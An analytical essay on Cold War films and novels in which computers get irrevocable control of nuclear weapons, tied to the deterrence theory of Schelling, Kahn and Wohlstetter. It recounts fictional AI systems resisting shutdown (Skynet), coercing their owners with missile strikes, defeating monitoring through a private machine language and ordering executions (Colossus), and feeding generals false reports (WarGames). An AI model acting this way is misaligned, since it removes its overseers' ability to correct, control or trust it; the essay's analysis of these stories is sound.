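# Cold War fiction of computers handed irrevocable control of weapons

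## The stories and the nuclear problem behind them

Between 1964 and 1991, British and American novelists and film-makers repeatedly told stories in which a government puts a computer in charge of its nuclear weapons, something goes wrong, and nobody can switch the computer off. The characters soon think of cutting its power, so each story needs a reason for the computer to stay on. The reasons differ, but most draw on the difficulty of making a threat of retaliation believable, which nuclear strategists had run into by the late 1950s.

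### The works in order

In 1960 Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation (a research institute that worked for the US Air Force), published *On Thermonuclear War*, which described an imaginary "doomsday machine" that would automatically destroy life on earth if an enemy crossed a stated line. Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) features such a machine. An American general sends bombers against the Soviet Union on his own initiative, and the attack threatens to set off a Soviet device that no one can disarm. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the United States gives control of its arsenal to a sealed computer, which joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and starts to rule by threat. Joseph Sargent's film adaptation, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), keeps that plot.

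In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager dials into what looks like a games company and starts a military computer on a simulated nuclear war, which the machine then tries to finish with real missiles. In *The Terminator* (1984), a soldier from the future describes Skynet, a defence network that judged all people a threat and set out to exterminate them. *Terminator 2* (1991) adds that Skynet struck when its operators tried to shut it down. The sequel opened a few months before the Soviet Union dissolved, and its young hero asks why anyone would attack the Russians, who are friends now. The name Skynet has outlasted the Cold War, and Fortune (2026) still used it as a comparison when reporting on a break-in by OpenAI's agents.

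Strategists and storytellers read each other's work. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960), who had worked at RAND, complained that "accidental war should not be left to novelists", but he conceded that the novelists had been more explicit in print than the analysts. The Bulletin's *Stanley Kubrick’s doomsday machine and ‘Dr. Strangelove’* reports that Kubrick learned of Peter George's thriller *Red Alert*, the source of his film, from a review in the same journal that praised the novel as an analysis of real strategy. *Fail Safe (1964) and Dr. Strangelove (1964)*, an online essay on the two nuclear-accident films, identifies Kahn as the model for the cold-blooded adviser in the first and as an inspiration for the title character of the second. Two decades later the writers of *WarGames* asked a RAND computer-security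 expert whether an outsider could dial into a military computer, and he told them that it was possible. The Terminator films draw less on the strategists' work, taking the arsenal and the computer as given and concentrating on the consequences.

### Why a threat to retaliate may not be believed

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker fear what will follow. Bombers within reach of Moscow deter an attack if Soviet leaders expect to lose the city in return. Kubrick's Dr. Strangelove calls deterrence the art of planting "the fear to attack" in an enemy's mind. *What I learned since I stopped worrying and studied the movie* (Lindley, 2009), a political scientist's teaching guide to the film, uses the line as a working definition. Lindley stresses the word "art" because fear depends on what the other side values and feels, which nobody can measure.

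*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) argued that a country deters attack by being able to make a second strike, meaning nuclear retaliation after it has already been hit. Many people in the 1950s assumed that owning the bomb was enough. The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that if the Russians had ten thousand warheads, each with its own missile, and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers, only an insane adventurer would attack. Rovere had assumed that the ten bombs would reach their targets. Wohlstetter estimated that even if the Americans dispersed the bombers to ten places and put them in very strong shelters, each would have about a one in a million chance of surviving the attack aimed at it. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, claimed that the United States could make a second strike. He said that after absorbing a surprise attack it could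 still launch a strike "fully capable of destroying the Soviet target system" (quoted in U.S. Naval Institute, 1964).

Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a second-strike force has to clear:

- operate in peacetime at a bearable cost, without accidents or false alarms getting out of hand
- survive the attack
- make the decision to retaliate and communicate it
- reach enemy territory with enough fuel
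- get through the air defences
- destroy the target in spite of shelters and evacuation

Five of these hurdles are largely matters of engineering and money. Making and communicating the decision is different, because it depends on particular people being alive, in contact and willing. The fictional computers take over this task.

Willingness is the difficult part. A threat's credibility is how likely the other side thinks it is to be carried out. A parent who threatens to cancel the family holiday has a credibility problem, because the children know the parent wants to go too. The problem is worse with nuclear weapons. Under mutual assured destruction, each side can destroy the other even after being struck first, so a war would ruin both. Lindley points out that once the missiles have landed, deterrence has already failed, and firing back saves nobody, invites further strikes and adds to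 the fallout. A surviving president would gain little but revenge. An attacker can work this out beforehand, and even a terrible punishment does little to deter an attack if it looks almost certain not to come.

It is unclear how much this mattered to real attackers. A leader who has just lost several cities may not stop to calculate, and an enemy would be rash to assume otherwise. Not everyone accepted that both sides would be ruined, either. The film's General Turgidson wants to strike first and expects to lose "ten to twenty million killed, tops", and Lindley points out that real advisers urged President Kennedy to strike first during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Someone who believes that a nuclear war is winnable is hard to deter, however credible the threat. Still, strategists took the problem seriously enough to look for remedies. Lindley names two. Retaliation could be made automatic,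 or it could be made unpredictable, for instance by letting lower commanders fire on their own authority. General Ripper exploits a plan of the second kind in *Dr. Strangelove*.

Missiles left leaders less time to decide. Bombers take hours to cross between the two countries, and Kubrick's president has time for a long telephone call with the Soviet premier because the planes are still more than an hour from their targets. An intercontinental missile makes the trip in about half an hour, and part of that passes before anyone detects it. Wohlstetter was already predicting in 1958 that the Soviet Union would be able to attack with essentially no warning. Decisions therefore depended heavily on early-warning systems, the radars, satellites and computers that report an incoming attack. An early example was the Distant Early Warning Line, a chain of radars across the Arctic built to spot bombers.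 A leader who receives a report of a missile attack has minutes to choose between firing on information that may be false and waiting for explosions that may kill everyone with the authority to fire.

One way to escape that choice is to build a fail-deadly system, which launches when it loses contact or power. A fail-safe system stands down instead, as a train's air brakes stop the train when the pressure drops. The missile silos in *WarGames* are fail-deadly. If they lose contact with headquarters, their computers treat this as a sign that an enemy has destroyed it, and they fire. An enemy then gains nothing by killing the leadership first, but the silos would also fire if a cable broke or the owner turned the system off.

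### Three things a state can hand over

Talk of "giving a computer control" of weapons runs together three grants that a government could make separately.

The largest power these stories give a computer is the decision to fire. In the film of *Colossus*, the president announces that the machine will judge from the intelligence fed to it whether an attack is coming, and will then act at once, "for it controls its own weapons" (transcribed in Sci-fi Interfaces' *Overview — Colossus*, 2019). The doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove* has less discretion. Its builders stored "a specific and clearly defined set of circumstances" on tape, and the computers only check whether those circumstances have come about. People made the decision to fire, but they made it in advance, without knowing the case it would apply to.

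A government can also keep the decision to launch and automate only its execution. Sources disagree about whether *WarGames* shows this or a transfer of the decision itself. The film opens with a drill in which many missile officers refuse to turn their launch keys, and their superiors replace them with a computer. SF Encyclopedia's *WarGames* describes this as a transfer of responsibility for responding to a Soviet attack. When the blog post Computational Complexity's *War Games* (2023) gave a similar summary, a reader objected that the computer was there to launch "on human authority". The plot supports the reader's view, because the machine first feeds the generals false reports that push them towards ordering a launch and, when that fails, tries to guess the launch codes. It would need to do neither if the decision were already its own. But the officers who refused to turn their keys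 had also been a check on the decision, and automating their job removed the last people in the chain who could refuse to launch.

Separate from both is protection of the machine against its owners. A state could let a computer decide and fire while keeping a switch on the wall, and it could equally put a harmless computer in a vault that nobody can open. The stories combine the three grants differently:

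| Story | Who decides to fire | Who carries it out | What protects the machine from its owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dr. Strangelove* | The machine, by rules fixed in advance | The machine | Its design: tampering sets it off |
| *Colossus* | The machine, by its own judgement | The machine | Its design at first, and later its threats |
| *WarGames* | People | The machine | A safeguard against enemies that also catches the owners |
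| Terminator films | The machine | The machine | Nothing its builders intended: Skynet fights back |

Letting a computer decide whether to fire weapons, or fire them itself, gives people a reason to want an off switch. They lose that switch only when the computer is protected against its owners, and people set out to provide that protection in only two of the four cases.

### Three senses of "irrevocable"

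Dr. Strangelove praises the doomsday machine for its "automated and irrevocable decision making process". *Colossus*, an online essay on the 1970 film, identifies "irrevocable control" over missiles as the premise audiences have to accept. "Irrevocable" can mean that nobody can recall an order, that nobody can alter a programme, or that nobody can remove a machine.

In *Dr. Strangelove*, a general orders an attack that headquarters cannot fully recall. When headquarters finally broadcasts the recall code to its 34 bombers, thirty acknowledge it and the Soviets have shot down three. A missile has destroyed the radio on the remaining plane, and its crew flies on to bomb a target. This was partly bad luck, but Lindley observes that two measures together made the general's order almost impossible to reverse, though each looked sensible alone: letting a base commander order an attack and fitting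 the bombers with radios that reject false messages.

The doomsday machine is an example of the unalterable programme. Its rules make no exception for a single bomber sent by a madman, and the Soviet premier cannot add one, though he wants to, because the machine is programmed to explode if anyone tries to disarm it.

With Colossus, the difficulty is removing the machine itself. The two governments can cut the link between Colossus and its Soviet counterpart, and they do, but the computers respond by launching missiles and the governments restore it. Irrevocable control is therefore best understood as control that those who granted it cannot take back, at least not without intolerable consequences.

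These properties can occur separately. A government cannot recall a ballistic missile in flight, but it can scrap its missiles whenever it likes. An organisation may be unable to operate for even a day without a system whose software its engineers rewrite every week.

In the stories, the machine stays in place because its builders designed it to, or because it uses force against anyone who tries to remove it. A rival explanation is that people come to rely on a machine until they can no longer manage well without it.

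## The doomsday machine: making a threat believable by giving up choice

The case for building a machine that its owners cannot switch off comes from the study of bargaining. Thomas Schelling made it in *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), four years before Kahn published his account of the doomsday machine. The essay argues that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself", and discusses house sales, wage talks and trucks meeting on a narrow road as well as massive retaliation. In a memoir, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he had the idea in graduate school while reading reviews, but not the text, of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the founding work of game theory.

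### Winning by giving up the power to retreat

In one of Schelling's examples, a buyer wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. If the seller knows this, the buyer gains little by announcing that he will not go above $16,000, because he obviously will if he has to. But if he makes a legally binding bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, then paying $17,000 would cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. His refusal to go higher is now genuine, and the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

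The bet is a commitment device, an arrangement that removes one's own later choices so that others believe a threat or a promise. Threats of mutual harm badly need such a device, because the person making the threat would rather not carry it out. Schelling wrote, "The more certain the contingent fulfillment is, the less likely is actual fulfillment". Someone making such a threat can therefore benefit from giving up the choice to back down, because the other side then gives way and the threat is never carried out.

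Schelling advised negotiators to leave the other party with what accident lawyers call the "last clear chance" to prevent a crash. His example is a driver who speeds up until he cannot stop, and lets the other driver see it. The better-known version comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. According to an essay in the New Statesman, a player could rationally feign drunkenness, or even throw the steering wheel out of the window. A driver who throws out the wheel wins if the other driver sees it go, can still steer and would rather live, but if both throw out their wheels at the same moment, both die.

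Schelling also described how such commitments can fail. If the house seller finds the third person and pays him to cancel the bet, the buyer is no longer bound by his limit. Someone who binds himself where the other side cannot see it gives up his freedom and gains nothing. Two people who bargain by post may each sign a final offer before the other's arrives, and then neither can change his offer.

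He was less worried about the size of a threat. He thought no threat was "too large" for deterrence, because nobody has to carry out a threat that works. Threatening motorists with prison for overstaying at a parking meter would be unnecessary but harmless, unless they found the threat too awful to believe. Size is a problem only when it makes a threat hard to believe, and making the punishment automatic removes much of that problem. A state that accepts both points has little reason not to threaten everyone.

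### The argument in numbers

In an invented example, a country would gain 10 from an attack and lose 25 from any retaliation. If it puts the chance of retaliation at *p*, its expected gain from attacking is 10 − 25*p*, which is positive whenever *p* is below 40%.

Suppose the attacker thinks there is only a 30% chance that the victim's leaders would have the nerve to retaliate. It expects to gain 2.5, so it attacks. Now suppose the victim installs a machine that always retaliates, and proves this to the attacker. The chance of retaliation rises to 100% and the attacker expects to lose 15, so it does not attack and the machine never fires. But if the victim keeps the machine secret, the attacker still believes the chance is 30% and attacks as before, and this time retaliation is certain.

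Any chance of retaliation above 40% would deter this attacker, even if it wasn't sure that the machine existed. If it thought there was a one in seven chance that the machine existed, it would raise its estimate of the chance of retaliation from 30% to 40% and no longer expect to gain by attacking, so a convincing rumour might be enough to deter it.

A solemn promise might also make a threat believable. In October 1962 President Kennedy announced that the United States would treat any nuclear missile fired from Cuba at a country in the Western hemisphere as a Soviet attack, "requiring a full retaliatory response upon the Soviet Union". *Nations have been known to bluff*, a set of extracts from Schelling's later writing on the blog Isegoria, includes his discussion of this declaration of "automaticity". Schelling doubted that a government obliged to look responsible could keep appearing impetuous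 for ever.

The defender cannot see the attacker's figures. An attacker that stood to gain 24 would hold back only if it thought retaliation at least 96% likely. A government that fears such an enemy will want the margin of safety that an automatic system seems to offer. Researchers have since used surveys to test whether people find automatic threats more believable.

### Kahn's three devices

Kahn took the idea to its extreme in *On Thermonuclear War*. In a passage that Air Force Magazine abridged as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (Kahn, 2014), he asked readers to assume that $10 billion would buy a device whose only function was to destroy all human life. Its owners might bury it thousands of feet underground, where no enemy could reach it, and connect it to a computer that received reports from hundreds of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded on American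 territory, the computer would set off the device.

Kahn called this the Doomsday Machine. Coding errors and the like aside, he thought it looked like the "ideal" way to deter a direct attack on the United States, because a Soviet leader who ordered one would automatically kill himself and his whole population. It would also be fairly cheap because, as Kahn's RAND colleague Daniel Ellsberg explains in *Omnicide*, the owner could keep the bombs at home or in the ocean instead of sending warheads halfway round the world. After Kahn's book appeared, Time magazine reported that the physicist W. H. Clark thought both superpowers could already build similar bombs simply and at modest cost.

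A single accident won't set off a machine that requires five explosions, but an enemy who knows the setting can explode four bombs without triggering it. Lowering the number allows fewer such explosions but makes an accidental end of the world more likely.

Kahn's Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine would deal with lesser offences, from serious aggression against other countries down to minor provocations. Its computer would have everything it needed to be "well-informed" about world affairs. The United States would write a criminal code detailing what the Soviet Union was not allowed to do, and would announce that the computer would blow up the world if it detected a violation. Americans could then lose interest in defence for good. But Kahn added that the Soviets would rush to build their own machine, and each side would hurry to publish its code first. The two codes would almost certainly conflict,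 since the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side to build a doomsday machine. Schelling's two bargainers face the same problem with the letters they post.

The Homicide Pact Machine is an arrangement in which each side's weapons automatically destroy the other side if deterrence fails, so it needs no world-destroying bomb. Kahn thought it had many of the Doomsday Machine's drawbacks in a milder form. Its main advantage was that nobody would be killed by their own country's weapons. He wrote that policy-makers and practical men preferred to be killed by the other side, though intellectuals might not care about the distinction.

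Kahn also listed six traits that a deterrent should have. John Wohlstetter (2010), in *Herman Kahn*, a compendium of Kahn's writing on nuclear strategy, gives them as frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, non-accident prone and controllable. The Doomsday Machine is extremely frightening, and its computer makes retaliation inexorable. But a deterrent cannot be both perfectly inexorable and perfectly controllable, because the more certain retaliation is, the less anyone can do to prevent it from happening by mistake.

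### Why the film's machine explodes if anyone touches it

In *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet ambassador learns of the doomsday machine by telephone while American bombers are flying toward his country. It consists of hydrogen bombs wrapped in a fictional substance called cobalt thorium G, whose fallout would kill all life on the earth's surface within ten months and keep it deadly for 93 years. President Muffley asks whether the Soviet premier is threatening to explode it. "It is not a thing a sane man would do," the ambassador replies, and explains that the machine triggers itself. A threat that no sane leader would carry out is hard to believe, so the Soviets built a machine that would carry it out without anyone's decision.

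When Muffley learns that any attempt to disarm the doomsday machine will also set it off, he asks how it can start by itself and yet be impossible to stop. Strangelove answers that "it is not only possible, it is essential", because the threat is credible only if the machine rules out "human meddling".

He does not explain why, but the reason is easy to infer. If the machine had an off switch, an enemy could destroy Moscow's missiles, then telephone the premier and point out that he had ten minutes to save his surviving people. The premier would have every reason to use the switch. An enemy who foresaw this would not fear the machine, just as a house seller who knew where to find the third person would not worry about the bet. The builders therefore had to prevent the machine's owners, as well as the enemy, from disabling it.

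The builders of the Soviet machine gave up their choice permanently, which Schelling's argument does not require. One of his examples is the time lock on a bank vault. It defeats a robber because the staff cannot open the door at night, even under threat, but they can open it in the morning. The Soviet builders can never retire their machine, even if relations improve. This is entrenchment by commitment. Entrenchment is the process by which a system becomes hard or impossible to remove, and here it happens because the builders ruled out removal in advance. A lock that expired every year would have let them reconsider, though an enemy might have waited for that date.

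Much of Kahn's list of traits appears in the dialogue. Strangelove calls the machine terrifying, simple to understand, credible and convincing. The ambassador adds that it was cheap, costing a small fraction of one year's defence spending when the Soviet government could not keep up with the arms race and its people were grumbling for nylons and washing machines. Nobody in the War Room claims that the machine is safe from accidents or easy to control, and the plot depends on those two missing traits.

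The ambassador says the deciding factor was a report that the Americans were working on something similar, and "we were afraid of a doomsday gap". The Carnegie Endowment (2002) put this line first in its selection of quotations for the film's 38th anniversary. The line is a joke about the "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in missiles that American politicians argued over around 1960. Building a second doomsday machine makes no strategic sense, because one already kills everybody. A second adds nothing to the fear and creates another computer that might misfire.

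The ambassador's source was the New York Times, and Muffley protests that he never approved any such project. Strangelove, however, had commissioned a study of one from the "Bland Corporation", a joke about RAND, and had turned the machine down after concluding that it "was not a practical deterrent". He still explains its logic with relish, and General Turgidson wishes the Americans had a doomsday machine too.

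Strangelove then asks why the Soviets told nobody, since a secret machine is pointless. The premier had planned to announce it at the Party Congress on Monday because he loves surprises. In the terms of the invented example, the Soviets had raised the real chance of retaliation to 100% but had not changed the Americans' estimate of it. In the film's opening narration, rumours of an "ultimate weapon" have circulated among Western leaders for more than a year. But the rumours did not include what would set the weapon off, so the leaders could not know which actions to avoid.

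Announcing the doomsday machine might not have stopped General Ripper, who launches the attack because he believes that Communists are polluting his bodily fluids. Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that madmen, like small children, often do not respond to threats. But the announcement might have worked on the sane officials above Ripper, by giving them good reason to ask whether one base commander should be able to start a war.

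### Orders that nobody could take back

The Americans have also given up some control in advance. Ripper acts under Plan R, which lets lower commanders use nuclear weapons if a surprise attack has disrupted the normal chain of command. Giving lower commanders such permission in advance, for stated circumstances, is called predelegation, and real governments have done it too. Turgidson reminds the president that he approved the plan himself, after a Senator Buford complained about the deterrent "lacking credibility". The plan was meant to show the Soviets that they could not escape punishment by destroying Washington.

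*Dr. Strangelove* shows precisely how the attack order becomes irreversible. The bombers are waiting at their fail-safe points, which they may not pass without a further order, when Ripper sends the attack code. Once past those points, they need no second order to continue. On receiving the code, the crews switch their radios to the CRM 114, which blocks every message that does not begin with the right three letters. Only Ripper knows the letters. Headquarters starts trying all of the roughly 17,000 combinations, which will take two and a half days, but the planes will reach Soviet radar cover in eighteen minutes.

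Ripper uses all this against his own president. He telephones Strategic Air Command to say that the planes "are on their way in and no one can bring them back", and suggests sending the rest of the bombers after them, since Soviet retaliation will otherwise destroy the country. He has left Washington with the last clear chance, and he expects it to choose total war. Turgidson argues for this, as Ripper hoped, on the grounds that twenty million dead would be better than a hundred and fifty million.

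Muffley refuses to accept that these are the only choices. He brings the Soviet ambassador into the War Room and offers the premier the bombers' targets, flight plans and defences, so that the Soviets can shoot them down. Meanwhile a British officer, Mandrake, works out the recall code from Ripper's doodles of "Peace on Earth" and "Purity of Essence". He persuades a colonel to shoot open a Coca-Cola machine for the change he needs to report the code from a telephone box.

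This resolves the crisis except for one bomber with a wrecked radio. Muffley tells the premier to put everything he has around that plane's primary and secondary targets. But the plane is leaking fuel, so its crew has picked a nearer target instead.

Schelling's tactic works by leaving the other side the last clear chance to avoid disaster, so it fails if the other side no longer has that chance. Schelling wrote in his essay that if the person under threat is already committed, the threat cannot deter and can only make the disaster certain. By the time the ambassador mentions the doomsday machine, the Americans have sent an attack that their president does not want, and it will set off a response that the Soviet premier does not want. Both men are trying to prevent the disaster, but each government has given up the means of doing so to make its threats credible.

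The film makes catastrophe more likely by having its doomsday machine go off after a single explosion, which Lindley calls "tremendously unrealistic." If the machine had required five explosions, as Kahn's did, the last bomber would have destroyed a missile base but the world would have survived. The higher threshold would have helped less if Mandrake had not guessed the recall code, because Ripper had sent 34 planes.

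### How the argument reached Kubrick

Peter George, who wrote *Red Alert*, was a Royal Air Force officer. According to Lindley, he was at an American airbase in Britain when a passing bomber made a coffee cup fall, and somebody remarked that this was how the Third World War would start. George wrote the novel in three weeks and published it in 1958.

Someone gave Schelling a copy of the novel on an aeroplane that year, and he liked it enough to buy about four dozen more to give away. Kubrick read a reprint in the London Observer of Schelling's article on accidental war, which discussed the novel, and contacted George. The three men then spent an afternoon working on the plot. They tried hard to have the fictional war start with missiles, which were replacing bombers in importance, but only bombers left the president time to face a choice.

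Ellsberg writes that Kubrick borrowed the name and concept of the doomsday machine from Kahn after discussing them with him. An essay that a user reposted on the Norwegian forum Hifisentralen says that Kubrick made his producer read *On Thermonuclear War* while they were planning the film. It adds that Kahn coined the name but took the idea from *Red Alert*, the novel on which the film was based.

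Kubrick took one of the film's working titles from Albert Wohlstetter. According to *Two of the MADdest Scientists* (Stillman, 2008), a history of the film's sources, he used "A Delicate Balance of Terror" for one of the earliest surviving scripts.

Kubrick made the material funnier. *Red Alert* ends more peacefully than the film, according to Deep Focus Review, and Schelling felt that one of the book's themes, how hard it is to start a nuclear war, got a little lost in the adaptation. Kubrick had a broader target than doomsday machines. In an interview that Stillman quotes, he complained that people were preoccupied with technical answers to the bomb and said, "Our theme is that there is no technical solution". Plan R and the coded radios are technical solutions too, as are the human reliability tests that should have kept Ripper away from a bomber base.

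### What a failure would cost

Kahn recommended against building the doomsday machine, but many people have taken him for its champion. In the 1960s The New York Review of Books summed up his public image with phrases such as "Our Lord of the Doomsday Machine". Linda Hall Library's *Herman Kahn* (2022) stated that he "proposed the idea", which is true only in the sense that he proposed it for discussion.

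Kahn wrote that he used to be wary of mentioning the doomsday machine, in case "some colonel" turned it into an official requirement, and that he was surprised to find that everyone opposed it. He thought most decision-makers would rather give in to an enemy almost to the point of surrender, or live with a large risk of surprise attack, than buy one. His argument that a sane leader might rationally choose to start a nuclear war gave his critics other reasons for alarm, but he presented the machine as a caricature to show what was wrong with relying on automatic and unlimited retaliation.

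Kahn accepted the argument from credibility, agreeing that the machine "maximizes the probability that deterrence will work". In a longer version of the passage, on the quotation site Quotewise, he also grants that it might minimise accidents and miscalculations. He still rejected the machine, because a failure "kills too many people and kills them too automatically".

The table uses invented figures to make the objection easier to see. The assumption is that the machine makes war much less likely, even after counting false triggers. Three billion was roughly the world's population in 1960.

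| Arrangement | Chance of war each year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deterrence | 1% | 100 million | 1 million |
| Doomsday machine | 0.3% | 3 billion | 9 million |
| Automatic retaliation with ordinary weapons | 0.3% | 100 million | 300,000 |

The doomsday machine prevents more than two thirds of wars but still multiplies the expected deaths by nine. To break even, it would have to bring the yearly chance of war below one in 3,000. No engineer could show in advance that a computer and hundreds of sensors were that reliable, especially when the machine explodes if anyone tries to change it. The calculation also treats thirty wars that each kill 100 million people as equal to one that kills everybody, even though survivors can rebuild after the smaller wars.

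Kahn's audiences seem to have taken the danger of accidents seriously without calculating it. John Wohlstetter records that Kahn asked people to choose between two systems. One was invulnerable but carried a 1% risk of accidental war. The other was safe from accidents but open to a clever attack. Most people preferred the second system.

Putting a person in charge of the machine would not have satisfied Kahn. He doubted that any government would spend billions of dollars to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the world. He also thought that a deterrent should not look too dangerous to bystanders. Perhaps two thirds of humanity, he wrote, did not feel that the Cold War was their quarrel "but feel it is their world". He worried about enemies too, because many people would regard building the machine as the most provocative act short of an attack. This suggests that the chance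 of war might rise before it fell, because the machine would deter nobody until it was finished, and an enemy that saw construction begin would have a reason to strike before then.

A defender of the machine could argue that an ordinary nuclear war would kill more than 900 million people, in which case the machine would lead to fewer expected deaths at the same odds. That death toll is plausible, since Ellsberg believes that the American war plans of the early 1960s would have starved nearly everyone then alive. But the defence still depends on the 0.3% figure, which no one can measure without building the machine and waiting.

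Automatic retaliation is easier to defend if the bombs are smaller. The last row of the table shows a machine that deters just as well but kills only as many people as an ordinary war would. On these figures, it beats both alternatives. This machine is close to Kahn's Homicide Pact Machine, and his complaint about killing too many people is much weaker against it, though the complaint about killing them too automatically still applies.

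Any threat with only one punishment also has a weakness. Schelling pointed out that an enemy who means to disobey and expects all-out retaliation has every incentive to begin with an all-out attack. Kahn thought the homicide pact especially dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre.

A defender might also ask for a cleverer computer. A machine that understood what Ripper had done, instead of checking a fixed list of conditions, could have let the single explosion pass. Kahn's Doomsday-in-a-Hurry computer, which has a good supply of news, would be better able to make such exceptions. But its owners would be trusting it to judge what counts as an attack, and they could not overrule it if it judged badly.

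## Colossus: a machine sealed against tampering that learns to give orders

Unlike the doomsday machine, the computer in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* can fit its response to the attack, so one stray bomber need not end the world. Jones, a naval commander in the Second World War according to his publisher Hachette, set the story in the 1990s, in a United States that has merged with Canada. Joseph Sargent's film drops the merger, but in both versions a government willingly gives the computer control of its missiles, then repeatedly tries to regain it.

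### The case for building it

When the film's president announces that Colossus has taken over the country's defence, he argues that everyone makes mistakes and that mankind can no longer risk making them. According to the Sci-fi Interfaces transcript of his speech, he says that Colossus "knows no fear, no hate" and cannot act in a fit of temper. This is a serious argument, because a frightened leader with ten minutes to interpret a radar report may fire in response to a false alarm. A base commander like General Ripper also could not start a war if a computer controlled his bombers.

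The novel's president also argues that the danger of war accumulates over time. Probe/Search, a blog that compares the two versions, quotes him borrowing the philosopher Bertrand Russell's remark that you can expect a man to walk a tightrope safely for ten minutes, but not for two hundred years. If accidental war has a 1% chance each year, the chance of avoiding it for two centuries is only about 13%. If a machine cut the yearly risk to 0.1%, the chance would rise to 82%. Russell campaigned to get rid of the weapons, but a president who thinks disarmament impossible might well prefer to give a machine control of them.

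SFFWorld's review *Colossus by D. F. Jones* (2015) notes the hope that a country with such a computer could also spend less on its army and more on its people.

A computer that controls every missile would be an enemy's first target, so the builders put Colossus inside the Rocky Mountains with its own reactor and a moat of radiation. At the start of the film, its designer, Charles Forbin, walks alone through the complex switching on the equipment, then leaves and seals it behind him. In the next scene, he tells the press that Colossus is "self-sufficient, self-protected, self-generated" (Sci-Fi Film Fiesta, 2020).

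The mountain protects Colossus from traitors as well as missiles. In the novel, Jack Fisher, one of the senior staff in the programming office, is a Soviet spy. If Forbin had put an off switch in that office, Fisher could have used it on the night of a Soviet attack.

But the rock and radiation around Colossus keep out everyone, including Forbin and the president as well as Fisher. Kirkus Reviews (1967) quoted the novel's line that "no human being can touch Colossus". In the film, Forbin later complains that his team spent eleven thousand man-years making it impenetrable. Colossus has no tamper trigger like the doomsday machine's, and at first it threatens nobody, but its owners cannot remove it because they cannot get in. To keep that option, they would have needed a way in or a trial period before connecting the missiles.

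### From a request to an ultimatum

Soon after activation, Colossus displays the message "THERE IS ANOTHER SYSTEM". The Soviet Union has built its own defence computer, Guardian. The CIA had seen signs of a large project but had not worked out what it was. Colossus then tells its operators to connect it to Guardian. In Hachette's description of the novel, the computer "shouldn't be able to ask at all", and in the film Forbin at first suspects a prank by his team.

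Forbin tests who is in charge by refusing an order from Colossus. Colossus normally repeats an unanswered order every half hour, so he tells it not to repeat this one. Half an hour passes in silence, and the staff conclude that they are still in control. But Colossus loses little by waiting, so its obedience is weak evidence of what it would do when it had a strong reason to refuse.

The president then allows the link anyway, because the Americans badly want to learn what the Soviets have built, so Colossus does not need to make threats at this stage. They plan to monitor the exchange and block any secrets. The two computers start with multiplication tables, reach calculus in less than an hour and go on to new results about gravitation. Then they devise a language that only they can read, which makes the monitoring useless. The Americans would have lost only some intelligence about a rival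 by refusing the link, but to refuse they would have had to worry more about their own machine than about the Soviet one.

Both governments now fear that the computers are trading defence secrets. The two leaders agree over a video link to disconnect the machines at the same moment, and not to reconnect them without consulting each other. This breaks the connection, but a map in the situation room shows Colossus trying one route after another to reach Guardian.

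Sci-fi Interfaces' *Routing Board* (2019), a critique of that map, objects that Colossus should have had no routes left to try. To isolate a knot in a fishing net, you cut the few strings that touch it, not strings elsewhere in the net. The post suggests that Colossus still had other channels because people were letting it do its main job, which requires more than 100,000 sensors and communication devices. Without any incoming signals, it could not warn of an attack, so the Americans could have isolated it properly only by giving up the defence it provided.

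Colossus demands the link back. The president refuses, arguing that if they give way now, it will be ten or twenty times harder to stand firm later. Colossus answers that "action will be taken" and fires a missile at a Siberian oil complex, while Guardian fires one at an air base in Texas. According to an annotated summary of the film, *Colossus*, both machines refuse to shoot the missiles down until they have their link. So they are using both their power to attack and their power to stop defending. The Americans reconnect in time, and Colossus destroys the missile heading for Texas. The Soviets are too slow, and the other missile wipes out the oil complex and a nearby town.

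To hold out, the governments would have needed missile defences that worked without the computers or, better still, a way to cut the lines between the computers and their launchers. They could also have told the public what had happened. Instead, Moscow blames a meteorite for what may be six thousand casualties, and Washington announces that a test missile malfunctioned and that Colossus dealt with it safely. The American story gives those who believe it good reason to be glad of Colossus.

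### Sabotage

Forbin flies to Rome to meet Guardian's designer, Dr Kuprin, where he hopes no machine can hear them. Colossus demands to know where he is, and Forbin's staff eventually tell it. Soviet agents then shoot Kuprin because the computers have threatened to destroy Moscow otherwise.

Colossus has no body. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* points out that it can launch missiles but cannot aim them. It also cannot pull a trigger, install a camera or build itself a voice. People do all of this for it because they may lose a city if they refuse. The meeting in Rome could have achieved something only if Forbin's staff had lied convincingly or the Soviet leaders had been willing to risk Moscow.

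Back in California, Colossus puts Forbin under constant watch. He persuades it that he needs private nights with a mistress, and his colleague Cleo Markham plays the part so that she can carry messages to the others. Forbin already thinks Colossus has grown too powerful to overload, but the programmers try anyway by feeding it a doctored version of an ordinary test program. Colossus notices and, according to TCM's *The Forbin Project*, orders the execution of two technicians and insists that the bodies stay in view for 24 hours.

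Overloading a computer might work if its makers know its limits. But Colossus had increased its own computing power about two-hundredfold soon after activation, so nobody knew any longer what it would take to overload it.

The most promising plan is to leave Colossus running but disarm its missiles. When missiles come in for servicing, crews will replace the triggers with dummies, so that the missiles still fly but the warheads do not explode. "Without its weapons," the film's president says, "Colossus is just a souped-up adding machine." The work should take three years, but Colossus speeds it up by ordering both governments to re-aim their missiles at countries it does not yet control, which requires servicing every warhead.

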